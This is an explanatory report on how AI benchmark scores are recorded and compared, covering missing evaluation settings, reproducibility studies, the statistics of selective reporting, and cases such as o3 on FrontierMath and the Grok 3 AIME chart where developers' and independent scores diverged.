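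Saved outputs can also serve purposes unrelated to the original score. Batzner and colleagues used results for individual questions from three datasets to estimate each question's difficulty and each model's ability together, a method from educational testing. Questions from Wordle Arena, a word-guessing test, were harder overall and varied more in difficulty than those from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The researchers expect GPQA Diamond to stop distinguishing between strong models sooner, a comparison that two average scores would not have supported.

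### How often the settings are missing

Evaluation Cards, by Reuel and colleagues, gives the widest count of missing information. They took published results from a repository that Batzner and colleagues maintain, which draws on leaderboards, papers, harness logs and volunteers' contributions. They added descriptions of the benchmarks and models, and wrote software to match different names for the same thing. By 4 June 2026 they had 101,955 results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks.

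The software then checked whether each entry contained the minimum needed for a rerun. The researchers set this minimum very low for ordinary tests, requiring only the temperature and the maximum reply length. For agents, they also required the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits. An entry is one model on one benchmark with one metric, while a pair is one model on one benchmark, whatever the metric.

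| Finding | Result | Counted over |
|---|---|---|
| At least one basic setting missing | 96.5% (48,698) | 50,461 entries |
| Maximum reply length missing | 95.6% | 50,461 entries |
| Temperature missing | 93.9% | 50,461 entries |
| Basic settings filled in by developers | 0.0% on average | 180 pairs with both developer and third-party results |
| Basic settings filled in by third parties | 16.6% on average | The same 180 pairs |
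| Only one party reports a result | 98.2% | 49,865 pairs |
| Scores differ by more than 5% | 7.2% | The other 1.8% of pairs, about 900 |
| Scores differ by more than 5% | 51.9% (94) | 181 groups of scores from several organisations for the same model, benchmark and metric |

The 0.0% for developers probably reflects, in part, how results reach the collection. Third-party scores often come from the logs of standard harnesses, which record the settings automatically, while developers' scores tend to come from tables in reports and on web pages. A developer that gave its temperature in an appendix could still count as having left it out if nobody copied the figure across. Still, a reader who relies on the public collection will find no settings next to developers' scores. Third parties did better on the same pairs, though they too left most of the fields empty.

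The two disagreement figures, 7.2% and 51.9%, measure different things. About 900 pairs have results from more than one party, but there are only 181 groups in which several organisations scored the same thing with the same metric. At least 700 of the pairs therefore contain no such group and cannot show a disagreement, yet they are included in the total used to calculate the 7.2%. Among the 181 groups, where organisations' scores could be compared, 51.9% differed by more than the threshold. This figure is more useful for judging whether published scores agree, although the groups are a tiny and probably unrepresentative part of the collection.

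The threshold, 5% of the metric's range (5 points on a scale from 0 to 100), is crude because it ignores sampling error. On the 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0, four more passes or failures move a score by 6.1 points, which can easily happen by chance. On the 14,000 questions of MMLU, a 3-point gap between two organisations is far more than chance would explain, but it still counts as agreement.

Errors in matching names add to the uncertainty. When the researchers checked samples of 200 by hand, the software had matched 98.3% of model names correctly but only 77.4% of benchmark names. Merging two benchmarks by mistake creates a false disagreement, and splitting one benchmark into two hides that several parties tested it.

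Reuel and colleagues also report that the median benchmark has only 10.7% of its documentation fields filled in. This figure is less informative than it seems, because much of the documentation comes from automatically generated descriptions. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks have one, so the median benchmark has none. Among the benchmarks with scores for GPT-5, those with a description had 93% of their fields filled in and the others 11%. A benchmark without a description may therefore score about 11% even if its paper is thorough.

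Developers were the only source for 15.1% of results on agent benchmarks, 12.5% on general benchmarks and 0.8% on safety benchmarks. Outsiders are therefore most likely to lack an independent score on agent benchmarks, where reruns cost the most and the harness has a large effect on scores.

### Where the rival scores come from

A release table usually includes competing models, and readers also need to know who tested those. Türkoğlu checked this in 40 technical reports. The sample came from Hugging Face's transformers library, a widely used collection of model code, as it stood on 13 November 2026. Of its 171 language-model architectures, 80 had no link to a paper in their documentation. The other 91 led to 82 papers. Of these, 64 introduced a model by name, dated from 2020 or later and covered more than one component. Türkoğlu drew 40 of the 64 at random, in proportion to the number from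 each period.

Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read every report separately and had to support each answer with a quotation and a page number. A script confirmed that the quotations existed, and a third model, Grok 4.7, settled disagreements. The script could not check whether a model had understood what it quoted, and no human has checked the answers. On the questions relevant here, the two readers agreed fairly well, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.73 and 0.77 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement).

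Of the 40 reports, 8 reran all their comparison models under one setup, 20 reran some, 2 reran none, and 10 were unclear, according to the list of individual results. Scores were copied from other reports in 22 of the 40, which is sometimes unavoidable because a developer may have no access to a rival model. Türkoğlu asks developers to mark the scores they copied.

Even 8 is a generous count of reports with third-party evaluation. The report on Mistral 7B was counted because it mentions an independent human evaluation, although Mistral produced the benchmark scores with its own pipeline. The study also covered only models with downloadable weights and a linked paper, which are among the easiest for outsiders to check. It provides no evidence about models that developers keep on their own servers.

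### Does sharing code and data help?

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2025, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues tested whether outsiders can repeat published results by trying to do so themselves. They chose 30 highly cited AI papers, ten each from 2012, 2014 and 2016, and dropped eight that needed unavailable data or special hardware. They spent up to 40 hours on each of the other 22, trying to reproduce the experiments without contacting the original researchers.

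They reproduced six papers fully and five partly, so half of the attempts succeeded at least in part. Attempts succeeded for 6 of the 7 papers with both code and data available, and for 5 of the 15 with only data. A single matching experiment was enough to count as partial success, and the team completed every experiment in only three papers.

With so few papers, the difference between 6 of 7 and 5 of 15 is at most weak evidence that sharing code helps. If sharing code made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear about 6% of the time by Fisher's exact test. Researchers who share code may also be more careful in general. Gundersen and colleagues cite Arvan, Pina and Parde, who tried to reproduce eight language-processing papers with open code and data and succeeded with only 25%. They also cite Edward Raff, who tried to rebuild the methods of 255 machine-learning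 papers without the original code and succeeded with 63.5%. These studies chose papers and defined success differently, so there is no single replication rate for the field.

Poorly documented or incomplete code did little harm to attempts to reproduce results, presumably because a reader can work out from the code what the researchers did. Problems with data were worse. Attempts failed for all five papers whose online dataset did not match the one described, and for all four that didn't explain how the researchers had divided the data into training and test sets.

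All of these papers predate today's language models, and reproducing their results usually meant training a system from scratch. Rerunning a benchmark on a finished model takes much less work, if the outsider can get the model. Gundersen and colleagues warn that experiments on commercial language models may be almost impossible to reproduce independently, because neither the code nor the training data is available.

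### Standards for recording results

Poor documentation was a known problem before the current efforts began. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) scored ten developers on 100 indicators of openness, and the average score was 37. None had published a third-party assessment of its safety measures, or one that outsiders could reproduce.

Every Eval Ever, the project of Batzner and colleagues, is an attempt to give all published scores a common format. For each run, a record contains:

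- who ran the test, and whether they also built the model
- the model, and the provider or software that ran it
- settings such as the temperature
- each score, with its metric, its range, whether higher is better and any estimate of uncertainty
- optionally, a separate file with the prompt, output and score for every question

If a setting is unknown, the record marks it as missing instead of containing an assumed default. Conflicting results are all kept, so both of LLaMA-65B's MMLU scores are on record, each with its harness. Converters turn the logs of three common harnesses into this format, so testers don't have to fill in forms by hand.

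The format accepts incomplete records because a strict one would have excluded most existing results. By May 2026 the repository covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, but 98% of its rows did not identify the service that ran the model. Evaluation Cards draws on the same repository, so the high rates of missing settings it reports are not independent evidence. Both projects make missing information easy to see, but only the people who ran the tests can supply it.

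Official guidance is still mostly voluntary. NIST took comments until 31 March 2026 on its draft practices for benchmark evaluations, which cover choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results. Another NIST document, AI 800-3, proposes a statistical method for estimating the uncertainty of benchmark scores and demonstrates it on 22 models and three benchmarks. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can choose to sign, is more demanding. Its safety chapter requires model evaluations to be reproducible, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes.

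The Network advises third-party evaluators to tune prompts and settings on one part of a benchmark and take the final score from another, typically 20 to 30% of the questions. If an evaluator tunes and scores on the same questions, the result may reflect how well the prompt fits those specific questions. To check for this, an outsider needs to know how the evaluator divided the benchmark as well as the final settings.

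Better records would make many published scores easier to check, but they would not show what a developer chose not to publish. With rollout cards, for example, a developer could submit a flawless record of its best run and leave out its other runs.

The Network advises evaluators to list the settings they tried and discarded, and to preregister their experiments, which means writing down and approving the plan before testing starts. If developers published these plans, readers could compare them with the results and notice what was missing. The Evaluation Cards field for linking to a preregistered plan is empty for all 635 benchmarks.

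## How does selective reporting distort a comparison?

A release table has room for only some of a developer's results, so the developer must choose which to show. Selective reporting means publishing only favourable results from a larger set. It can make a comparison misleading even when every number in the table is correct and reproducible.

*Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (Leech et al., 2024) sorts the ways of inflating a benchmark result into three groups. Contamination means information about the test set reaches the model, for example because the training data contained the questions. Cherry-picking means choosing the most flattering of several real results. Misreporting means describing results wrongly or misleadingly, for example by presenting success in any of five attempts as ordinary accuracy.

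The groups overlap, because a developer that tries many settings on the test set and keeps the best is both cherry-picking and letting the test set shape the model. Podstawski (2026), in *Big Claims, Small Margins*, found code that did this in research on classifying documents in networks, such as papers linked by citations. When Podstawski repeated the procedure with simpler models, choosing settings by their test score instead of their score on separate validation data added 0.30 points on average and 0.91 at most.

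### What a developer can choose

A developer that wants a better-looking table has at least six things to choose from:

- **Datasets:** leave out the benchmarks on which a rival does better.
- **Metrics:** report whichever measure of success gives the larger lead.
- **Settings:** try twenty prompts and publish the highest score.
- **Seeds:** run the same test ten times and publish the best run.
- **Variants:** train several versions of the model and publish the best one's score.
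- **Rivals:** leave out a strong competitor, or run it with poor settings.

The choice of which methods to compare against can matter more than all the other choices. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed 82 papers that use machine learning to solve equations related to fluid flow. In 76 of them, the researchers claimed to beat a standard numerical method, usually on speed. In 60 of those 76 (79%), the standard method was a weak baseline, meaning a fair comparison would have used a faster version. A common mistake was to time the standard method at a much higher accuracy than the new one, even though the standard method also runs faster at lower accuracy.

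McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons using stronger baselines, and the standard method won seven. In one of the other three, the new method's speedup fell from 1,000 times to 7 times.

*Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes a similar case in language-model research. Chandak and colleagues re-examined seven papers that all reported improving a model's reasoning with reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs. They could not confirm the gains, because the papers reported much lower starting scores for the models than other researchers had.

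Some reported gains remain even when the baselines are carefully tuned. Podstawski tuned four methods that need little compute on 24 document-classification tasks and compared them with the best published results from methods built on language models. One of the four came within 3 points of the published result, or beat it, on 15 tasks. But the published result was significantly better on 12 of the 22 tasks where Podstawski could test the difference.

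### Selection without intent

Researchers often select results without meaning to mislead. They look harder for bugs after a disappointing score than after a good one, and many sensible steps like this together raise published scores.

McGreivy and Hakim looked for the combined effect by comparing the 76 papers that claimed a speed advantage with a random sample of 60 papers on a related technique that is known to be slower than standard methods. The abstract mentioned relative speed or computing requirements in 80% of the first group and 8% of the second. They attribute this partly to researchers' well-meant tendency to take more interest in where machine learning helps than in where it doesn't, and partly to journals and employers that reward positive results. They call their findings evidence of biased reporting, not proof.

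Mistakes can have the same effect as a badly chosen rival. In one study that Podstawski checked, models that used only the text of papers in the Cora dataset scored about 29%, and the researchers concluded that the text was of little use. Their released code paired texts from one file with labels from another that listed the papers in a different order. Podstawski's simple text classifier scored 29.1% with this error and 80.9% with the labels in the right order. Podstawski could not establish whether the published result came from that code.

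A reader who sees only the final table usually can't tell a deliberate choice from an accident, and both distort the comparison in the same way.

### Two equal models and ten benchmarks

Suppose models A and B are equally good, and each is equally likely to score higher on any of ten benchmarks. Each developer runs all ten and publishes results for four.

Suppose A has an even, independent chance of winning each of ten benchmarks, and its developer publishes only four of the results. The developer can show A winning all four if A won at least four of the ten. Of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely outcomes, A wins three or fewer in 1 + 10 + 45 + 120 = 176 and at least four in the other 848, so the probability is 848/1,024, or 83%. If the developer had to name the four benchmarks before running them, the probability would be 1/16, or 6%.

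B's developer has the same 83% chance. Both developers can truthfully publish a table in which their own model beats the other on every row if A wins four, five or six benchmarks, which happens in 210 + 252 + 210 = 672 outcomes, or 66% of them.

A model that does well on one mathematics test tends to do well on another, so real benchmark results are not independent. Suppose that five of the ten benchmarks test mathematics and five test programming, and that the same model always wins all five in a subject. A's developer can then publish a clean sweep if A wins at least one subject, which has a probability of 75%. The probability that both developers can publish a clean sweep is 50%. If one model always wins all ten benchmarks, these probabilities fall to 50% and zero. Selective reporting can therefore distort a comparison most when developers can choose from many unrelated benchmarks and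 the models perform similarly.

### Choosing datasets in practice

*Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (Roque, Soares and colleagues, 2024) tested on real data how much the choice of datasets can favor a method. It compared 13 forecasting methods, seven classical and six based on deep learning, on public datasets such as monthly tourism figures and daily traffic. The paper counts 13 datasets but lists 14. The researchers measured each method's error on each dataset, ranked the methods on different subsets of the datasets, and looked for the subsets that made each method look best.

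With four datasets chosen to favor them, 46% of the methods could come first and 77% could come in the top three. With three datasets, the figures were 54% and 92%. These are realistic numbers of datasets, since forecasting papers typically use three to six. Adding datasets helped only gradually. Going from three to six cut the risk of naming the wrong method as the best by about 40%, but 77% of the methods could still reach the top three.

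Some methods gained much more from dataset selection than others. Informer and TCN, two deep-learning methods, ranked anywhere from 1st to 13th depending on the dataset. A researcher could make Informer look like the best method on up to five datasets, and TCN on up to six. Roque and colleagues show that researchers could publish such results, but not how often they have. Their definition of cherry-picking also includes choosing a few unrepresentative datasets at random.

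Selective reporting can make even a useless idea look good. Dau, Bagnall and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this in *The UCR Time Series Archive*, using a collection of 85 datasets for classifying time series. They invented a way to compare two series that deleted the first quarter of each and then used the standard method. In a mock paper, they presented real results from 20 datasets on which it had a lower error rate than the standard method. On the full collection, counting only improvements of at least one percentage point as wins, it won on 19 datasets and lost or drew on 66.

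### The best of several tries

A developer can also choose between several scores on the same benchmark. In best-of-N selection, the developer tests N versions or settings and publishes only the highest score. If the scores are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation *s*, and no version is truly better than another, the highest score on average exceeds the mean by the following amounts.

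| Tries | Expected excess | Excess if *s* is 2.2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56*s* | 1.2 points |
| 10 | 1.54*s* | 3.4 points |
| 27 | 2.0*s* | 4.4 points |

The last column uses the standard error of a 60% score on 500 tasks. Most of the benefit comes from the first 10 tries, and going from 10 to 27 adds only about one point.

These figures are too high for versions of a model that all attempt the same 500 tasks. Tasks that happen to suit one version probably suit the others too, so the scores are correlated. When every pair of scores has correlation *ρ*, the expected excess shrinks by a factor of √(1 − *ρ*). At a correlation of 0.75, the expected excess for the best of 27 falls from 4.4 points to 2.2. At a correlation of 1, all versions get the same score, so choosing the best one adds no excess.

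The right correlation is hard to know, as Yang and Chen (2026) show in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*. They trained five versions of a small Qwen model and tested them on MMLU and GSM8K. The correlation between versions was 0.90 across all individual questions but only 0.46 for overall scores, the average of the two benchmarks. GSM8K has far fewer questions than MMLU, so it accounted for 91% of the random variation in that average, and the versions agreed much less on GSM8K. When Yang and Chen treated whole MMLU subjects, instead of single questions, as the randomly sampled unit, the correlation between overall scores rose to 0.92. By the formula above, the best of 27 versions would exceed the mean by about 1.5*s* at a correlation of 0.46 and 0.6*s* at 0.92.

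A developer can also publish the best of several runs of one model. Given the run-to-run differences that Bjarnason and colleagues measured, the best of ten runs would score roughly 1.1 to 3.0 points above the mean, if the mean lay about halfway between the best and the worst.

Part of a best-of-N gain can be real. If the 27 versions differ in quality, the highest score tends to belong to one of the better ones, and choosing it is a normal part of development. Only the part due to luck disappears on new questions, so a developer can separate the two by choosing a version on one set of questions and publishing its score on another.

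A leaderboard selects in the same way even if nobody withholds a result, because the model at the top is usually both good and lucky. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated its size on 14 benchmarks. For SWE-bench Verified, they repeatedly drew a random sample of 268 of the 500 tasks, ranked the 173 entries again, and measured how much better the winner did on the sample than on the full benchmark. They then scaled down the average difference, because the full benchmark is less noisy than a sample, to estimate how much of the top score was luck.

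On SWE-bench Verified as it stood in February 2026, the estimate was 0.9 points, and subtracting it lowers the leaders' score from 79.2% to 78.3%. The record rose 13 times during 2025, and 7 of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Across the 14 benchmarks, the estimates ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, with the largest on a benchmark of only 50 tasks.

Xu and colleagues checked the method by ranking models on half of the tasks and scoring them on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 to 0.73 points. But the correction covers only luck in the choice of tasks, and can't account for versions that a developer tested and never submitted. Keeping the questions secret doesn't remove the winner's curse. Adding questions reduces it, but halving it takes about four times as many.

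### Why significance tests fail

Researchers often support a claimed improvement with a p-value, the probability of a result at least as good as the one observed if the new method were no better than the old one. They usually call the result significant if the p-value is below 0.05. The calculation assumes that nobody chose the datasets after seeing the results.

In *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking*, Komiyama and Maehara (2018) calculated how selective reporting can make a new method falsely appear better. If the method is no better than the old one and its developer reports only one dataset out of *N*, the probability that at least one dataset gives a p-value below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95^*N*, which is 40% for 10 datasets and 64% for 20.

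Requiring more datasets makes a false claim easier if the developer can still choose which ones to report. If it reports the best 10 out of 30, the average improvement on those 10 is about 1.1 standard deviations by luck alone. For 10 datasets, an average above 1.645/√10, or 0.52, counts as significant. If the developer reports the best 100 out of 300, the average is still about 1.1, but the threshold falls to 0.16. The larger table therefore looks like stronger evidence, although selection produced the whole effect. Komiyama and Maehara prove that a developer can get a significant result this way whenever it reports clearly less than half of a large enough collection.

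A stricter p-value can allow for selection if it is calculated by comparing the reported average with what the best 10 of 30 datasets would give by chance. But this requires knowing that there were 30 to choose from. It also penalises honest developers, because one that picked its 10 datasets at random would need an average improvement of more than 1.1 standard deviations, instead of 0.52, to reach significance.

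Komiyama and Maehara therefore prefer to check results after publication. An inspector draws other datasets at random from the same collection, runs both methods on them and compares the average improvement with the published one. If the averages are *m*₁ on *n*₁ published datasets and *m*₂ on *n*₂ inspected ones, both in standard deviations, the inspector calculates

*Z* = (*m*₁ − *m*₂) / √(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)

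and suspects selection if *Z* is above 1.645. If the developer reports an average of 1.1 on its best 10 datasets and the inspector finds zero on another 10, *Z* is 2.5.

One study compared two standard methods, logistic regression and gradient-boosted trees, on 66 real datasets. The trees were better on average. A researcher who reported only the five datasets most favourable to logistic regression could claim that logistic regression was better, with a p-value of about 0.0026. An inspector who drew five datasets at random detected the selection in 959 of 1,000 trials.

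The check works only if both sides accept the collection the tests are drawn from and the inspector can run both models. Agreement is a reasonable assumption for a fixed archive of datasets, but there is no agreed list of everything a general-purpose language model should do. A model with a real but narrow strength would also fail if the inspector drew tests from outside its speciality.

### Correcting for the number of tries

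When researchers disclose how many comparisons they made, a reader can correct for them. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons. The Holm correction, which is slightly less strict, multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons, the next smallest by one less than that number, and so on.

Lin and Lin give an example of how much selective reporting can change a conclusion. They tested whether a ranking based on all available benchmarks predicts results on unseen ones better than a ranking based on ten selected benchmarks. In one version, which excluded benchmarks with inconsistent test conditions, the larger set improved the rank correlation by 0.024, with a 95% interval from 0.002 to 0.050. If they had published only that comparison, readers would have had no reason to doubt that the improvement was significant. But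 it was one of twenty comparisons, and after the Holm correction its p-value was 0.61.

Lin and Lin also correct for benchmarks that measure nearly the same thing, because this overlap can tilt an average towards one skill. When they added four copies of a benchmark to their collection, models moved by an average of 1.95 places in the ranking under equal weighting. Giving less weight to benchmarks with similar descriptions reduced the average shift to 0.63 places.

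Companies rarely disclose how many versions of a model they tried, so Yang and Chen calculate how many hidden versions there could be before a published lead stops being statistically significant. In their example from the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, the top model led by 2.61 standard errors, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.0045. The Bonferroni correction multiplies this p-value by the number of versions, so the lead stays significant at the 0.05 level with up to 11. Allowing for correlation between versions raises the limit to between 13 and 17, at the correlations of 0.42 and 0.56 that they mainly use. The lead would not be significant with 27 versions, the number of Llama 4 variants that Meta tested privately on Chatbot Arena before one release.

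Most leads on that leaderboard are too small for hidden versions to affect whether they are significant. Yang and Chen examined 394 leads between neighbouring models from different developers, and 391 were not significant even assuming no hidden versions.

### When leaving results out is harmless

Developers have good reasons to omit some results. A benchmark may be irrelevant to a model's purpose, too expensive to run, or flawed, as Terminal-Bench 2.0 was with its 28 faulty tasks. A table of every available benchmark would also be hard to read.

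Limited space is a weak excuse for hiding results. Dau and colleagues point out that one small chart can summarise any number of datasets and that researchers can put the full results online. They accept other reasons for leaving out datasets if the researchers state them. In one paper they praise, the researchers used 17 datasets because their algorithm was slow and those datasets were small, which had nothing to do with how well the algorithm scored. A developer that drops a benchmark as broken should likewise be willing to drop it when its own model leads.

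Selection does little harm if readers can see what the developer selected from. In the coin-toss example, A's developer could show the four wins, say that A lost the other six benchmarks, and link to all ten results. For best-of-N selection, readers need to know how many versions and settings the developer tried, how it chose between them, and preferably how the chosen version scored on fresh questions. They need the same information about the comparison scores, including which ones the developer copied and how much tuning each rival received.

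Preregistration goes further by removing the choice, if the plan fixes the benchmarks, metrics, settings, rivals and treatment of failures. Researchers can still change the plan if readers can see the changes. Podstawski wrote a protocol before the first trial runs and logged later changes with dates, including two reporting rules added after seeing interim results. McGreivy and Hakim also recommend registered reports, which remove much of the incentive to report selectively because a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study whatever the outcome.

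A plan is hard to enforce when the benchmark is public, because a developer can run the test privately first and register the plan afterwards. From about 2006 to 2011, researchers who wanted access to the UCR archive had to pledge informally to test on all of its datasets, but some tested on only a few. Dau and colleagues suspect that some of these researchers didn't cite the archive because they wanted to avoid drawing attention to the broken pledge. Preregistration is more convincing if the developer can't have seen the test before registering the plan, either because someone else is keeping the questions secret or because nobody has written them yet.

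## How far have developers' scores differed from independent ones?

Measuring how far developers' scores are off in practice requires comparing them with third parties' scores for the same models on the same benchmarks. Calculating the room for selection in a results table doesn't show the size of the actual gap. Well-known disputes are a poor guide to the usual gap, because they became well known for their large gaps. They are more useful for working out where a gap came from.

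### Paired scores

Epoch AI, a research institute that runs many benchmarks, compared developers' scores with its own on the 198 science questions of GPQA Diamond. For each of eight developers, it used the best model that it had also tested.

| Model | Developer's score | Epoch AI's score | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 |
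| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 |

Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch AI used one from another tester that the company endorsed. The other seven developers' scores were 1.1 points higher than Epoch AI's on average. None of the gaps is statistically significant, including the one for Llama 4, which was at the centre of a dispute over another leaderboard. All the gaps are below the 5-point threshold that Reuel and colleagues use for a disagreement.

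Epoch AI concludes that systematic overestimation is rare. Its standard errors were 2.0 to 3.2 points, so a gap between a developer's score and Epoch AI's had to exceed about 4 to 6 points to count as significant. The data therefore rule out large exaggeration on this benchmark, but not exaggeration of a point or two.

GPQA Diamond is also one of the easiest benchmarks to run the same way twice, but developers' and independent scores on it have not always matched. Anthropic reported 65% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI averaged 55%, give or take 3 points, over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributes the gap to different settings but can't tell which ones, because testers often don't publish their prompt and temperature.

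*Close, But How Close?* (2026), a larger study, found a larger gap. It was Sam Donahue's project at SPAR, a fellowship programme for AI safety research. Across 194 pairs of scores, the developers' scores were 5.0 points higher on average, with a 95% interval from 3.5 to 6.6. If the pairs are independent, this interval implies a standard deviation of about 11 points for individual gaps. A minority of very large gaps pulls up the average, so the typical gap is probably smaller than 5 points.

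American and Chinese developers did not differ significantly. The p-value for that comparison is 0.29 in SPAR and 0.13 in Donahue's *About This Project* (2026).

The 5.0 average is approximate. According to SPAR's *How We Built This*, the project started with about 7,700 scores from three collections, and only 15 benchmarks had enough overlap to use. A language model matched the names and helped to judge whether two tests had the same setup. Donahue's own audit lists 27 problems with the method, including a bias towards the reasoning versions of models, so some pairs may compare two different versions. The project's example of a typical pair is MiMo-V2-Flash on GPQA Diamond. The developer reported 83.7% and the third party 83.5%, a gap of 0.2 points compared with the average of 5.0.

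SPAR calls the difference "over-reporting", but some of it may come from independent scores that are too low. When Epoch AI ran open-weight models through different hosting companies, some companies rejected requests or returned empty or truncated replies. These problems were worst for new models, which independent testers are in a hurry to test. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reports that its model scored 23 points higher on tau-bench through MiniMax's own interface than through the standard one.

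Such differences can be larger on agent benchmarks than on GPQA. Epoch AI found that changing the harness alone shifted GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. This could explain why the gap is about one point on GPQA and five across a wider set of benchmarks, though neither study tested that explanation.

### o3 on FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a collection of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems that Epoch AI introduced in November 2024. According to Fortune (2025), models such as GPT-4 and Gemini solved less than 2% of them at the time. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had scored 25.2%. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI tested it and got about 10%.

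Sampling error can't account for a 15-point gap, since the margin of error on the difference is about 7 points. But Crouse (2025) points out in *OpenAI's o3* that both the model and the test had changed since December.

OpenAI probably tested o3 on an early set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used a later set of 290. A score of 25.2% on 180 problems is about 45 correct answers. If the later set included all the early problems, a model that solved the same 45 and none of the new ones would still score 15.5%. The change of problems would then explain at most 10 points of the 15-point gap, and probably far fewer, because o3 would be expected to solve some of the new problems.

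OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, had said that OpenAI's higher score came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that o3 could do far more computing per problem than usual. OpenAI's December results also included a lower score, which matched Epoch AI's, according to a TechCrunch story reprinted by BusinessGhana. This is the best evidence that the extra computing accounted for a large part of the gap. Epoch AI also suggested that OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness.

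Candid.Technology's *OpenAI’s o3 model scores lower than initially promised* reports that Wenda Zhou, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, explained the gap by saying that OpenAI had tuned the released o3 for cost, speed and practical use, unlike the version in the December demonstration. Tests by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a different set of reasoning benchmarks, support this. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports that the foundation found the released o3 did significantly worse than the December preview.

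Together these differences could easily produce the whole gap without OpenAI having made up a number. But OpenAI had two December scores and chose to headline the one that buyers of the released model would not get. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the 15-point gap came from the model, the budget or the harness. Epoch AI had earlier had the same difficulty with a smaller model, o3-mini, which it also scored lower than OpenAI did. "We lack full insight into their methods", it wrote in a comment quoted in *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*.

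The case drew more suspicion because OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. OpenAI could see the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still finishing in January 2025. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the arrangement and did not get it until shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the arrangement.

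The Decoder reports that OpenAI made only a verbal agreement not to train its models on the material. There is no public evidence that it broke the agreement. Access to the answers also doesn't explain the gap well, because OpenAI probably owned most of the problems in Epoch AI's test too, so any benefit would have raised both scores. But even the independent 10% came from a test whose answers OpenAI had largely been able to read. Other developers had no such access, because Epoch AI could not share the problems without OpenAI's written permission.

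Both scores are now only of historical interest, because Epoch AI replaced the original benchmark with *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* in June 2026, after a review found errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which left 338. On the 43 hardest, known as Tier 4, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026.

### The Grok 3 chart

In February 2025, xAI published a chart in which two versions of its Grok 3 model beat OpenAI's o3-mini on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for school students. Data Phoenix gives the scores as 93.3% for Grok 3 and 90.8% for Grok 3 mini. Both scores used cons@64, in which the model attempts each question 64 times and its most common answer counts.

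Voting helps when a model's wrong answers are scattered. If a model gets a question right in 26 of 64 attempts and no wrong answer appears more than ten times, the vote gives the right answer, although a single attempt would succeed only 41% of the time. Unlike pass@5, where any success counts, voting doesn't require anyone to know the right answer, so a user could do the same but would have to pay for 64 attempts instead of one.

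Without voting, Grok 3 scored 77.3%, so voting added 16 points. The chart had no voting (cons@64) score for o3-mini-high, the strongest setting of OpenAI's model. Tech Edition (2025) reports that both Grok models scored below o3-mini-high on first attempts. xAI's Igor Babushkin replied that OpenAI had published misleading charts too, though those had mostly compared OpenAI's models with each other. An independent researcher then drew a chart with cons@64 scores for nearly every model.

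Nobody disputed the individual scores, but the comparison was misleading because it showed results with voting for only one side. That choice also seems to have been unnecessary. According to *Grok 3 Scales Up*, Grok 3 mini beat o3-mini-high without extra computing on three other tests, including GPQA and the previous year's AIME.

LLM Reference, a site that collects scores, still lists the pooled 93.3% in its AIME 2025 table. The test is now easy for leading models, and 15 entries score higher. The 93.3% entry is dated 17 February 2025, the day xAI launched Grok 3, and has no harness or test version recorded. Grok 3's successor, Grok 4, is four places lower with 91.7% on single attempts.

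### The coding tables of September 2026

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all released models within a few days of each other around the start of September 2026. Each company published a table that compared its model with others on coding and related work. On DeepSWE, a set of 113 software tasks, the companies reported these scores for their own models:

- Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1: 67.4%
- Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash: 73.7%
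- OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra: 74.1%
- Meta's Muse Spark 1.3: 75.4%

Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, shows that these numbers come from more than one experiment. Google and Meta, for example, took their rivals' scores from the public DeepSWE leaderboard. Epoch AI explains that the leaderboard runs every model four times in the same simple harness, counts timeouts as failures and excludes infrastructure errors. A developer may have made different choices when testing its own model. Chance may also explain some of the differences. If each model attempted each of the 113 tasks once and errors were independent, a lead would have to exceed about 12 points to be significant by a rough standard. The scores here span 8 points, though the repeated runs and shared tasks lower that threshold somewhat.

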